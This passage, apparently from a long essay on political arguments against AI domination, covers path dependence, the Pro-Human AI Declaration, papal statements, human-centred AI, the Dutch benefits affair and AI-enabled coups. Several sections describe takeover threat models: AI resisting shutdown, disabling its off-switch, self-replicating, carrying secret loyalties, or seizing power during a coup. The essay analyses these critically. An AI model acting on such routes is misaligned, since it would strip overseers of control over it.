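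Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* grants that the signatories mean well but calls their ban "misguided and potentially dangerous". The charge of danger is more serious, because precaution is also a reason to avoid dangerous policies. If a ban could also lead to an irreversible disaster, both sides could appeal to precaution and would have to argue about which disaster was more likely.

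### Habits of deference

Economists call a development path-dependent when early choices persist after the reasons for them have gone. Their favourite example is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with an inferior layout because everyone had already learned it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for a better layout was poor. Both sides could agree that the keyboard had persisted, but they disagreed about whether this did any harm.

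An argument for limiting AI has to show that deferring to machines in small matters makes it harder to refuse them in large ones. The invented ministry that automated its flood-defence grants shows one way this could happen, since the officials who might have taken the work back had left. But people have sometimes stopped relying on machines quite easily. In 2006 almost every Dutch municipality used voting machines. Campaigners then showed how easy the machines were to tamper with, and within two years the government had decided to return to voting with paper and pencil.

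The Dutch could go back to paper ballots because almost anyone can learn to count them in an evening. A country that had let AI run its tax system for 20 years would need thousands of people with skills that take years to acquire. Path dependence therefore supports rules that preserve scarce skills and ways of working without AI, and that make public bodies plan how they would replace a system. It gives much less support to a ban on superintelligence, because a country could become this dependent on quite ordinary software.

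That is also an advantage, because someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still worry about gradual disempowerment and look for evidence of it in offices and hospitals today. It is hardest to show that deference spreads from one kind of decision to another. A driver who follows her navigation app has learned that it is good at finding routes, which gives her no reason to want it to make laws. Deference seems more likely to spread inside institutions, where a minister who has saved money by automating grants will look for something else to automate.

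The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of principles drawn up at a meeting in New Orleans that January, uses this reasoning in two clauses. One, about habits, is that systems should empower their users "rather than enfeeble" them. The other, headed "Avoid Societal Lock-In", opposes any development of AI that would irreversibly limit people's agency over their future. The lock-in clause comes closest to a ban on machine domination itself, since it covers a loss of control by any route, including one that everybody welcomed.

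### Refusing rule by things

According to the argument from principle, machine rule is wrong in itself. Immanuel Kant distinguished persons, who have dignity, from things, which have a price and which people may use for their own ends. A thing that ruled persons would reverse this order, even if nobody suffered.

But the principle does not directly forbid research that might lead to a machine ruler. It is always wrong to convict someone known to be innocent, yet societies keep criminal courts that will certainly convict some innocent people by mistake, and try to reduce the risk. Likewise, a person who would never accept a machine ruler still has to ask how likely a particular experiment is to produce one, which makes the argument a precautionary one again. The principle applies without any forecast only where machines already decide what happens to people.

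Pope Leo XIV mostly uses the scenario to justify limits on AI now. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. He returned to the subject on 30 October in an address to experts whom the Pontifical Academy for Life had brought to the Vatican. *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026) offers five considerations, the second of which is that machines are tools and not persons. He quotes the encyclical's statement that AI systems have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from the inside what love, work or responsibility mean.

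The third consideration is that people must never delegate certain decisions. Leo's examples are lists of suspects and border-control databases, which risk reducing a person to a piece of data. He also says that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always remain subject to effective, informed and responsible human control. This is a different demand. If a border agency let software refuse travellers but a trained officer could reverse any refusal, the agency would break the rule against delegation but might still have the control Leo requires.

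None of this depends on machines ever ruling anyone, and the Pope used the word "domination" in a different sense. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026) reports that when he presented the encyclical in May, he said people must free AI from the logics that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". An instrument needs a user, so he meant domination by humans.

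Leo came closest to the scenario when he spoke about weapons. According to The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026), he had heard "very troubling voices" warn of autonomous weapons systems beyond effective human governance, and these conversations helped convince him that AI had to be disarmed. If nobody can govern a weapon, people cannot take back the power it has over them. In July the Holy See Press Office (2026) published a letter in which the Cardinal Secretary of State gives two further reasons for the encyclical, the potential misuse of algorithms and "the loss of human agency in critical areas". The second resembles gradual disempowerment, though it could just as well describe a patient who cannot find out why a computer denied her treatment.

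Leo also made a precautionary point in the October address when he said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. He added that the future of AI is not predetermined, and that people have a responsibility to guide, change and sometimes refuse its uses. This contradicts the "silent consensus" that Dean Ball described within the industry. Anyone who wants limits has to believe something like Leo's claim, because people have no duty to prevent an outcome they cannot prevent.

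The argument from principle relies on machines being things. If an AI system one day had experiences, its rule would no longer be government by a thing, and Leo's second consideration would not apply. Sparrow's argument would still hold, because he objects to any master whom people cannot check, conscious or not. The principle does, however, have the advantage of ruling out government by a system with no will at all, which is hard to describe as domination under Pettit's theory.

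A person who held the principle absolutely would have to refuse AI rule even if it were the only way to escape a deadly arms race. Few people would go that far, and most would probably treat the principle as a strong presumption, which is roughly how Sparrow treats freedom.

### Rules that would help anyway

Campaigners who use the shared remedy avoid forecasts. They point out that the rules they want would do some good even if machine rule never became possible. Most of the Pro-Human AI Declaration takes this approach. Only about seven of its 33 principles mainly concern people losing control of AI or of their future. The rest deal with monopolies, children's safety, privacy, addictive chatbots, labels on AI-generated content and the legal liability of companies.

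Its preamble describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decision-making roles. This race would concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines", a phrase that covers both the machines and their owners. The preamble also mentions an influential fringe that wants to alter or replace humanity, which fairly describes successionism.

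The signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, which use all four kinds of argument without separating them. The first clause calls human control "non-negotiable", which sounds like a matter of principle, but the third prohibits superintelligence only until scientists and the public are satisfied. The first clause also lets people choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" to AI, which on its own would allow them to hand over control. Together with the clause against lock-in, it permits delegation on any scale as long as people could reverse it.

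The campaign around the declaration relies even more on present harms. The campaign group Ekō is collecting signatures for it, and Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) blames AI for surveillance, addicted children, propaganda and higher energy and healthcare bills, all to make the rich richer. It names Elon Musk and Sam Altman as the people treating the world as a laboratory. It presents machines themselves as a threat mainly in a phrase about "runaway AI" and a line about AI wiping people out. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026) announced a separate advertising campaign, with a budget of up to $8 million, aimed at Americans already feeling AI's impact. The advertising began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

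People can support the same limits on AI for different reasons, which makes for a broad coalition. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* reports that a scientist who leads an organisation concerned about AI risk has praised the Vatican, although the Pope's main reasons differ from those of most people who fear superintelligence.

The scenario adds to the case for a rule only when present harms are not enough to justify it. Suppose that a law making hospitals keep enough doctors who can work without AI would cost $10 million a year and prevent $8 million a year in harm from software failures. The law would not be worth having on those figures alone, but it would be if it also made machine domination slightly less likely and voters valued that at more than $2 million a year. Two voters who agreed about the law's effects in hospitals could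 then disagree about the law because only one of them took the scenario seriously.

Rules for present harms can also be too weak to prevent machine rule. A tribunal that restores a claimant's benefits does nothing to restrain a superintelligence, but a parliament that set up such a tribunal might believe it had dealt with both problems. People separately dispute whether talk of machine rule helps or hinders action on nearer harms.

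### Human-centred texts that are about something else

Documents that demand human control often have little to do with machine rule. For example, UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021, allows people to rely on AI for efficacy, but only humans may decide to cede control, and only in limited contexts. It also says that people should generally not leave life-and-death decisions to AI, and that states should not give AI systems legal personality.

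This text's stated concerns are human rights, accountability, discrimination, surveillance and the environment, though a reader who came to it from Sparrow or Mowshowitz might take it for a treaty against machine domination. It comes closest to that scenario when it remarks that AI could, in the long term, challenge people's special sense of experience and agency. That concern is about how people will see themselves, and it could come true even if humans still made every important decision.

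The Luxembourg Declaration, which Humanists UK proposed to the international humanist movement in 2025, is similar. International Policy Digest's *The Humanist Case for Governing Artificial Intelligence* introduces it with Hinton's warning that humanity may be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". The ten principles it then describes are mostly about other things, such as biased recommendations in courtrooms, displaced workers, misinformation and fair pay for artists, though one concerns future generations and AI's potential to alter human civilisation. Hinton's warning comes from the article rather than the declaration, and the humanists' case would be almost as strong without it.

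Ethical norms that China's government issued in 2021 give people the right to refuse an AI service, withdraw from dealing with a system, and stop its operation at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023, also demands human control and calls for a people-centred approach. Neither document justifies this demand by describing machines in power.

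The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese national standards committee published in September 2024, lists among its risks a takeover in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from humans. Its reasoning is precautionary. Two months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The ordinary fear of a computer error would have been reason enough for that commitment.

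"Human control" also leaves open which humans are in control. A government could keep every AI system under its command and use those systems to watch its citizens. This would satisfy what most of these texts say about human control, though UNESCO's Recommendation opposes mass surveillance and social scoring. Pettit would still object, because he counts control by officials whom citizens cannot check as domination.

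### Which rules need the scenario?

| Proposed rule | Reason that does not need the scenario | What the scenario adds | Does the rule depend on the scenario? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Operators must be able to stop a faulty or hacked system | The switch has to work on a system that resists | Only in its stricter form |
| Ban on self-replication | Programs that copy themselves can overload networks | Copies could survive a shutdown | Partly |
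| Prohibition of superintelligence | Fear of extinction or mass unemployment | People might never regain control | Partly, but it does depend on superintelligence being possible |
| No legal personhood for AI | Companies could shift blame onto their software | AI could lawfully own property and hire people | No |
| Appeal to a human | Automated decisions can be wrong or unfair | People stay practised at overruling machines | No |

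Laws that give humans a role in automated decisions are much older than the present debate. A French law of 1978, written with filing systems rather than superintelligence in mind, prohibited courts from judging a person's behaviour based on an automated profile of their personality. Since 2018, European data protection law has let people contest certain fully automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

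Self-replication has an equally ordinary history. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a program that spread between computers far faster than he had intended and disabled about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at that time. An engineer who remembers this has good reason to oppose self-copying AI. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, however, puts self-replication in the same clause as systems that improve themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction, and that grouping suggests that its drafters had a takeover in mind.

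The off-switch is the rule that people most easily underestimate. Almost every industrial machine has one, and the declaration's requirement that operators be able to shut powerful systems down "promptly" would suit a factory robot. Guarding against takeover also requires that the system be unable to disable the switch, persuade its operators to leave it alone or keep a copy of itself elsewhere. Guarding against gradual disempowerment requires a society that could manage without the system, which no engineer can build into it. An inspector might therefore certify a switch that worked perfectly even though no government would dare to use it.

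The rule against legal personhood gives little protection against machine domination. It prevents an AI from owning property, making contracts and going to court in its own name, which could bring it wealth and influence. But companies are already legal persons, so an AI that in practice made all of a company's decisions could do the same things in the company's name while the directors signed the papers. The stronger reasons for the rule concern responsibility. Leo warned in October that giving AI systems rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed dealing with a faceless entity.

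Of these five rules, only the ban on superintelligence would be pointless if superintelligence were impossible. It would also require people to give up far more than the others, because it would deny them whatever benefits such a machine might bring. A government that wanted to take precautions but wasn't sure of the danger might start with the other four, which it would be less likely to regret.

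### Is it a mistake to put humans at the centre?

Some critics accept limits on AI but object to making humans the standard. Mark Ryan's "We're only human after all" (2024) examines 20 texts on human-centred AI using the ideas of the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Foucault thought that "the human", as an object of study, had existed only since about the end of the eighteenth century and might one day disappear like a face drawn in sand. Ryan begins one part of his case by noting the irony that Ben Shneiderman, a leading advocate of human-centred AI, has called for a "second Copernican revolution" to put people at the centre of AI, when Copernicus is famous for moving people away from the centre.

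Ryan's main complaint is that human-centred AI has no real opponent. He finds nobody who calls himself machine-centred, and thinks advocates invented the position to attack it. Companies can then adopt the human-centred label without changing much, which he calls "human-washing". He has a point about the label, since IBM, Google and Microsoft all use it. But he overlooks successionists such as Richard Sutton and Ginevra Lily Davis, who do not call themselves machine-centred either but are content for machines to take humanity's place. Gradual disempowerment could also happen even if nobody wanted it, so the argument against machine domination does not depend on having an opponent.

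His second objection is that definitions of the human have been used to exclude people. Slave owners and the perpetrators of genocide described their victims as less than human. Ryan fears the same could happen if people come to merge with AI, because those who refused or could not afford to might count for less. This is a serious problem for anyone who justifies human authority by some special human quality, such as reason. The republican argument does not depend on such a quality, because it applies to any being that makes choices and is subject to somebody else's power. It would therefore protect people with and without implants equally.

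Ryan also finds an inconsistency in the demand for more human control. Its advocates trace AI bias to human sources (biased data, designers and users) and then propose more human involvement as the solution. This is a strong objection to the claim that human control makes decisions fairer, but a weaker one to the claim that people should be able to overrule machines, which does not assume that people judge better. Voters may well replace one prejudiced mayor with another, but they still have a power over their mayor that they would not have over an impartial machine that nobody could remove.

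Finally, Ryan asks whether anything needs to be more human-centred when putting humans first has already caused climate change and species loss. A supporter of handover could develop this into an argument for machine rule, since an AI government might protect forests and oceans that human voters neglect. One can reply that whose interests count is a separate question from who decides. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person and appointed two human guardians to speak for it. The river's Māori tribes nominate one and the Crown nominates the other. The river's interests count in law, and people still make the decisions. UNESCO likewise includes both human oversight and flourishing ecosystems in the same document.

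This separation does not fully answer the objection, because people who hold all the authority may keep ignoring the river. But a machine that did not care about rivers might ignore it too. Ryan acknowledges the complaint that Foucault offers no appealing alternative to humanism, and says his work gives little clear guidance about what to do next.

Posthumanists, who question the boundary between humans and everything else, go further. The political scientist Nandita Biswas Mellamphy (2021), in *Re-thinking “Human-centric” AI*, traces the demand for human control to a long tradition of mastery, which held that reason should rule the body, men should rule women and masters should rule slaves. She quotes Aristotle's claim that tame animals "are better off when they are ruled by man", because this preserves them. She thinks rules meant to keep AI as a tool repeat this pattern and may reproduce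 its hierarchies.

Aristotle's claim that tame animals are better off under human rule could also be used to argue that humans would be better off under a benevolent machine. If that argument doesn't justify humans ruling others, it doesn't justify machines ruling humans either. A posthumanist who rejects all mastery should therefore reject machine domination, and what Biswas Mellamphy calls critical posthumanism seems to reject it. Critical posthumanism treats humans, animals and machines as developing together, but she concedes that it does not give up human oversight altogether.

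She contrasts it with speculative posthumanism, which would remove humans "from the seat of command" and eventually phase out human-centred perspectives. This raises the question of how people would think about being governed by AIs that had surpassed them. Imagining this may be worthwhile, but as a political programme it would replace one master with another, and objecting to mastery is no reason to prefer the new one.

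### If AI systems had interests of their own

A harder objection is that some future AI systems might themselves be victims of domination. Imagining the Digital Future's *We may lose the exceptionalism of biological life* predicts that people will come to see artificial general intelligences as full members of humanity. It would apply to them the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that prohibit slavery and give everyone recognition as a person before the law. From this point of view, Wiener's comparison between intelligent machines and clever slaves is more than a metaphor, and an off-switch is the kind of unchecked power that Pettit condemns.

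The Pro-Human AI Declaration says that governments must not grant AI systems legal personhood and that developers should not design systems "such that they deserve personhood". *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* interprets the second half as a call not to build AI that can feel. It suggests that the real motive may have been liability, since a company cannot shift legal blame to an AI that is not a legal person. Its interpretation assumes that any being that can feel deserves personhood, which is debatable. Cows can feel, and most countries protect them from cruelty without making them legal persons.

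Not building such systems would be the simplest way to avoid wronging them, but nobody knows which designs would produce feelings, so a developer could break the rule without noticing. The two halves of the clause would then conflict, because the system would deserve personhood and the law would permanently refuse it. Leo's position has a similar difficulty. His claim that AI systems have no experiences is partly empirical, and if it were false of some system, he would need another argument against giving that system rights. His concern about responsibility could remain, since a company should answer for the harm it causes whether or not its software can suffer.

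People could protect such a system's welfare without letting it govern, by forbidding cruelty to it and keeping a copy whenever they switched it off, so that switching it off would be closer to anaesthetising it than to killing it. A strict republican would reply that a well-treated slave is still a slave, and would be right by the standard Sparrow applies to humans. Anyone who uses that standard to reject rule by machines has to accept that it might one day also count against human rule over machines.

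Even then, equal political rights would not follow straight away. Democracies give each person one vote, which works because people cannot copy themselves. An AI that could might do so before an election and outvote everyone else, without breaking any rule and perhaps without ill will. Humans could reasonably refuse it a vote while it had that ability. A ban on self-replication, which its supporters propose to protect people, might therefore also be a condition for ever treating such a system as an equal.

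## The view that the danger is people who own AI

Some critics think the danger is people using AI to dominate others, rather than AI itself ruling people. They would aim limits on AI at whoever builds, buys and commands it. The media scholar Joseph Jones takes this position in Scientific American's *AI Doesn’t Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do*. His examples are practices that people chose and profited from. He writes that insurers monitor customers' sleep apnoea machines to deny them coverage, and that period-tracking apps share intimate details with Facebook.

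A company that can switch off its software still controls it, even if its customers have no way to check the company. But Jones's examples show companies exploiting people, which is not quite the same as ruling them.

### How dependence becomes domination

Jonne Maas's doctoral thesis in philosophy at Delft University of Technology, *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), explains more carefully how owning a system can amount to ruling the people it affects. Maas studies AI in fields such as healthcare, finance and public administration, and distinguishes a system's "shapers", who develop and deploy it, from the "affected", who live with its results. She argues that the shapers dominate the affected by Pettit's standard, because their power is superior and unaccountable.

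Maas uses Cristiano Castelfranchi's theory of dependence to show that the power is superior. One person depends on another if she needs the other's action or resources to reach her goal. The other person has power over her because he can help or refuse. Suppose a bank uses machine learning to score loan applicants. An applicant cannot approve her own loan, so she depends on the bank and its software. She therefore also depends on the people who chose the software's data and decided how many errors were acceptable and how much the score would count. Each of them may have very little influence, but Maas is concerned with what they can do together.

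Everyone depends on other people, and this is usually harmless. Maas thinks this dependence becomes domination when the people who shape an AI system do not have to answer for what they do. If most earlier applicants from one postcode failed to get loans, a lending system may learn to reject new applicants from there, and then use those rejections as further evidence. A rejected applicant may be unable to find out why they were rejected or who was responsible, since the designers never wrote such a rule and may not be able to see it in the finished system.

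Maas thinks the degree of domination depends on the applicant's alternatives, how much she needs the loan, and whether anyone is answerable. A person who wants some spare cash and can try five banks is hardly dominated, while a family that needs a home and has only one lender is in a much worse position. But if all five banks bought the same scoring software, the first applicant would have fewer alternatives than she thought.

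The two parts of this account are in some tension. Designers find it hard to answer for a learning system partly because they cannot fully predict or control it, but the less they control it, the less sense it makes to call the system's power theirs. Maas concedes in a footnote that the shapers' power also depends on the system. That dependence hardly matters for a loan program, because the bank chose to use the program and can stop. But if nobody could stop the system, Maas's account would describe something close to machine domination, which the shapers had allowed to happen.

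In a later chapter, Maas traces the problem to the freedom that market economies give innovators. New technology often reaches the public before any regulator has examined it, and people who object must then prove it does harm. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, schools and universities had to change their examinations quickly, and some adopted detection tools that falsely flagged students for plagiarism. Maas concludes that successful innovators dominate everyone in a digital society, including people no system has harmed yet, because the next release could affect anyone.

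This seems too broad, and it invites the objection that everybody is unfree under the republican definition of freedom. But Maas does not think innovators dominate people in medicine or the car industry, where regulation is much stricter. Her conclusion is most convincing for products that people cannot avoid and that no public body can stop. Her example of Elon Musk fits this description. He refused to turn on Starlink satellites for a Ukrainian attack on Russian forces, so a country at war depended on one man's decision.

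### Who ruled the Dutch parents?

During the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit cheats. It ordered many to repay entire years of benefits, which ruined some families. A risk-scoring system helped select applications for officials to check, and it counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

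Maas discusses a simplified version in which the software allocates benefits by itself. In the real case, power was spread among several institutions.

| | Power over a parent | Who could check that power |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Made the strict law on benefits | Voters, few of whom were affected |
| Tax authority | Chose the risk indicators, stopped payments and demanded money back | Parliament, the courts and the data protection authority |
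| Official handling the file | Judged whether the parent's documents were good enough | Superiors, or a court if the parent appealed |
| Highest administrative court | Could overturn repayment orders, but upheld the strict approach until 2019 | Parliament, by changing the law |
| Risk-scoring software | Affected whose application an official examined | The tax authority, which could switch it off |

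The critics are clearly right that people were the rulers in this case. The software could not take anyone's money, and the tax authority could have stopped using it at any time. But "owner" is a misleading word for a public body acting under a law that an elected parliament had passed, and someone who watched only technology companies would have missed the affair.

The parents also had a right of appeal, which should have prevented domination, but many could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong, and some who asked for their files received pages that were mostly blacked out. Judges still upheld the repayments for years. The affair supports Maas's demand for accountability that works in practice, but better software alone would not have protected the parents, because the law was harsh and human investigators had pursued many of them.

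### What institutions would repair it?

Maas does not think everyone could have equal power over AI, because most people lack the knowledge or the wish to build it. She would instead make the people who shape AI answerable to others, starting with outside audits. A company that audits itself leaves the judgement to the people whose power needs checking. An outside auditor could have found the nationality indicator in the Dutch system before it caused years of harm.

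Maas also wants the people affected by AI systems to take part in designing them, and not only when a developer chooses to invite them. She compares a developer with that choice to a dictator who consults his subjects but may ignore them at any time. The European Union's AI Act has this weakness, since it says that providers should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant" and that deployers "could" involve them.

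In a chapter written with Aarón Moreno Inglés, Maas proposes giving participation "teeth". The law would require every design team to include an independent person trained to identify the groups a system affects and to check that developers take those groups' views into account. Developers would have to publish what the groups told them and how they responded, and participants could contest the result. Maas and Moreno Inglés also think participants need to be able to refuse a system altogether.

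The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects that participation is slow and expensive and may lead to worse decisions. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept the expense but reply that representatives can take part on everyone's behalf. They also recommend experiments with ownership, such as cooperatives that run their own digital platforms. Cooperatives would help their members most. An employee-owned bank, for example, could still dominate its loan applicants, who would need their own rights against it.

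In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, the artist and researcher Anaïs Daly (2026) suggests a more modest rule. Before signing an AI contract, public bodies should publish what data the system needs, who may use it and who can suspend the system if something goes wrong. People would then have time to object. Naming who can suspend the system is useful whether one fears rule by AI's owners or by AI itself, because if nobody can, the system may be on its way to machine domination.

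### Central planners and common sense

In *How AI Fails Us*, a Harvard discussion paper, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) object to leading laboratories' goal of building machines that work independently and outperform people. They argue that this goal itself concentrates power, because a laboratory that measures success by how much a machine can do without people will spend more on the machine and involve as few people as possible. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in a single year, when OpenAI had about 150 employees. The researchers, some of whom worked at Microsoft, calculate that this was roughly as much capital per person as Soviet planners directed in 1975.

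The comparison is memorable but limited, because Soviet planners could order factories to make tractors, whereas OpenAI had to find customers. The economic argument that aiming for general, autonomous intelligence is unproductive has also aged badly, since companies now rely on such systems for much of their work. For example, Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

Their political point has held up better. They observe that both the great hopes and the great fears about advanced AI depend on a small group controlling it. Optimists want to fund the few people who might build a machine that benefits everyone, while pessimists want those people to keep it under tight control so it does not destroy humanity. Fear of machine rule can therefore become a reason to give the owners of AI more power.

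As an alternative, Siddarth and colleagues recommend many separate projects that help people cooperate, in the tradition of Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy. They also praise AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, because it complements the work of medical scientists. But AlphaFold came from DeepMind, one of the laboratories they criticise, which shows that a tool can make its users more capable while a very large company still owns it.

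In *The Danger of Smart Ideologies* (2023), Peter Bloom, a professor of management, looks for power in the assumptions built into AI systems. He uses "smart hegemony" for the way AI makes the assumptions of an existing social order, above all capitalist ones, look like objective facts. He thinks the usual work on biased AI is too shallow to reach these assumptions. The Dutch case illustrates his point. Engineers could have adjusted the risk scores so that the software selected Dutch and foreign parents equally often. The software would still have flagged parents as suspects, and the country would still have chosen to look for fraud among benefit claimants rather than, say, wealthy taxpayers.

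Bloom calls fears of an AI takeover overblown and misguided. He thinks people expect machines to seek mastery because people have sought it, and he cites the scholar Gregory Jerome Hampton's comparison of robots with slaves. This may explain some films, but it does not answer the argument that a machine could seize power as a means to another goal. For example, the war machine imagined earlier resisted its commanders only in order to win, without needing any desire to rule them.

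Bloom also wants people to use AI against existing hierarchies, for example through chatbots that advise people setting up cooperatives. But whoever owned the chatbots could change the advice, so his proposal would need something like Maas's institutions.

### Seizing power without many helpers

The critics discussed so far mostly worry about companies and governments that already have power. AI might also help someone take power illegally, which until now has required many people's cooperation. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within days.

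Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse. They describe three ways in which it could happen:

- Leaders replace people in the army and government with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone builds a secret loyalty into a system, and other institutions adopt the system without detecting it.
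- A few people have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI systems internally, describes a scenario in which an executive at an AI company and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model and begin using it to consolidate their own power. Because the company has not released the model, outsiders might not know there is anything to investigate.

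The danger from personal loyalty grows as alignment improves, if alignment means only that a machine does what its owner wants. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build AI that refuses to help with coups, and several independent parties to share the most powerful capabilities. In its constitution, Anthropic already asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic makes the request.

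Some people who fear an AI takeover will be uncomfortable with an AI that refuses illegitimate orders, because they want AI to obey, and such an AI must judge for itself which orders are legitimate. But refusing is much less dangerous than intervening. A machine that declines to arrest members of parliament does what a conscientious soldier would do, and leaves people to decide what happens next. If it removed the president who gave the order, it would have the final say over the government, like the guardian in Alexander's "Kemalist AI".

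### Would the owners stay in control?

A person who used AI to seize power might soon lose that power to the AI. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* points out that a coup leader would have to trust AI with a great deal of power and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI secretly had its own goals, the coup would give it an excellent opportunity to take over. So preventing human coups would also block one route to an AI takeover.

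Even a legitimate ruler could face a mild form of this problem. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian governments might lose control, notes that AI makes a state more capable but its leaders dependent on AI agents and the companies that supply them. Rulers have traditionally protected themselves by dividing their forces so that no single general could take over. This works with AI only if no single group can block every way of recovering control. Three security agencies that watched one another would provide little protection if they all relied on the same company's data centres.

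Owners could also lose control without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that this could happen even if AIs were aligned to particular people or groups. Civilisation might still move towards results nobody wanted, such as growth for its own sake. In Robert Wiblin's write-up of the interview, Duvenaud compares today's owners to the English aristocracy, who held the land and the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings likewise went from absolute rulers to figureheads.

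These examples show that people at the top can lose control without anyone taking their property. But the aristocrats and kings lost power to other people, such as manufacturers and ministers, so the examples are weaker evidence that machines could take power this way. The process also took generations, so an aristocrat's tenant in 1800 would have gained little from knowing that his landlord's great-grandchildren would have less power.

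The critics can therefore be right about who dominates people now and wrong about who will do so later. But a claimant whose payments stop may be unable to tell whether a minister ordered it, a company's software made a mistake, or a system that nobody controls any longer made the decision. By republican standards, she is unfree in all three cases if nobody has to answer to her.

It does matter which kind of ruler would treat her worse. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, considers this in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought published as a rough note. He thinks it plausible that future AI systems will live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. In a discussion of the same title, one commenter replies that several people had already considered the question and concluded that a human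 takeover would probably be better.

The comparison with a random person is not very helpful, because people who carry out coups are likely to be unusually ruthless. An AI that had taken over would not be typical either, since it would already have defied the people it was supposed to serve. Nobody has good evidence about either group, so it would be unwise to accept a much greater risk of one kind of takeover to avoid the other.

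### How many people should hold the most powerful AI?

Some policies present this choice. A government that feared machine rule might license only a few companies to build the most powerful AI, so that inspectors could watch them closely and no careless developer could release a system beyond anyone's control. The licence holders would have a capability that nobody else could match. Giving that capability to many more people would make a monopoly on power less likely but create more chances for somebody to lose control of a system.

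An invented example shows how the two risks interact. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of losing control of its AI over ten years, independently of the others, and the chance of a holder seizing power is 20% divided by the number of holders, because rivals can resist. The last column assumes that better safety methods reduce each holder's chance of losing control to 0.2%.

| Holders | Someone loses control | Someone seizes power | Sum of the two risks | Sum with better safety methods |
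|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 20.0% | 22.0% | 20.2% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 6.7% | 12.6% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 2.0% | 20.3% | 4.0% |
| 30 | 45.5% | 0.7% | 46.2% | 6.5% |

Three holders are safer than one or ten with the original figures, but ten become safer than three with better safety methods. Research on controlling AI could therefore make spreading power less dangerous, which gives critics of the owners a reason to support that research. The real figures are unknown, and rivals might collude or race each other instead of keeping one another in check.

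People who fear AI's owners say that a licensing system would suit the largest companies, some of which might benefit from warnings of doom. People who fear machine rule answer that wide distribution cannot be undone, since a government can withdraw a licence but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers both concentrated and widely distributed AI and concludes that "neither pattern is automatically safe". Much depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold whoever has the AI to account. The paper also warns against treating concentration as a catastrophe in itself, because one must still explain why the available means of correction would fail.

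A government can soften the trade-off by limiting how many organisations build powerful AI while allowing more to check them. It could license three developers and still require outside audits, records of every instruction to the most capable systems, and approval from more than one institution for dangerous uses. Courts and opposition parties could use AI as good as the government's to challenge its plans. But if they all used the same model, a hidden flaw or secret loyalty could affect them all at once. They would need models from different developers to avoid that, and each additional developer would add to the risk that one loses control of its AI.

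## Whether AI could come to subordinate human decisions

The first step of the argument against machine domination is only the claim that AI could come to hold power over people that they cannot take back. Even this claim assumes that AI could be capable enough to hold such power and could seek it or be given it. It also assumes that people could lose power as AI gained it and fail to reverse the loss.

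The routes to machine rule rely on these assumptions to different degrees. In a takeover, AI must seek control and defeat anyone who resists. Gradual disempowerment requires weaker assumptions about AI but stronger ones about society, because people must keep relying on AI even as they lose influence by doing so. A deliberate handover does not require AI to seek power. Evidence that makes one route unlikely may therefore leave another as likely as before.

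### How capable would AI have to be?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) describes two feedback loops that could speed up AI progress. In one, AI helps build better AI. In the other, AI earns money that pays for research to make it more profitable. Diminishing returns could stop either loop. But if AI keeps improving, and companies and armies keep using it in cars, phones, stock markets and drones, people could be outnumbered by systems that do many things better than they do. If those systems could coordinate, no single one would have to surpass people at everything to disempower them.

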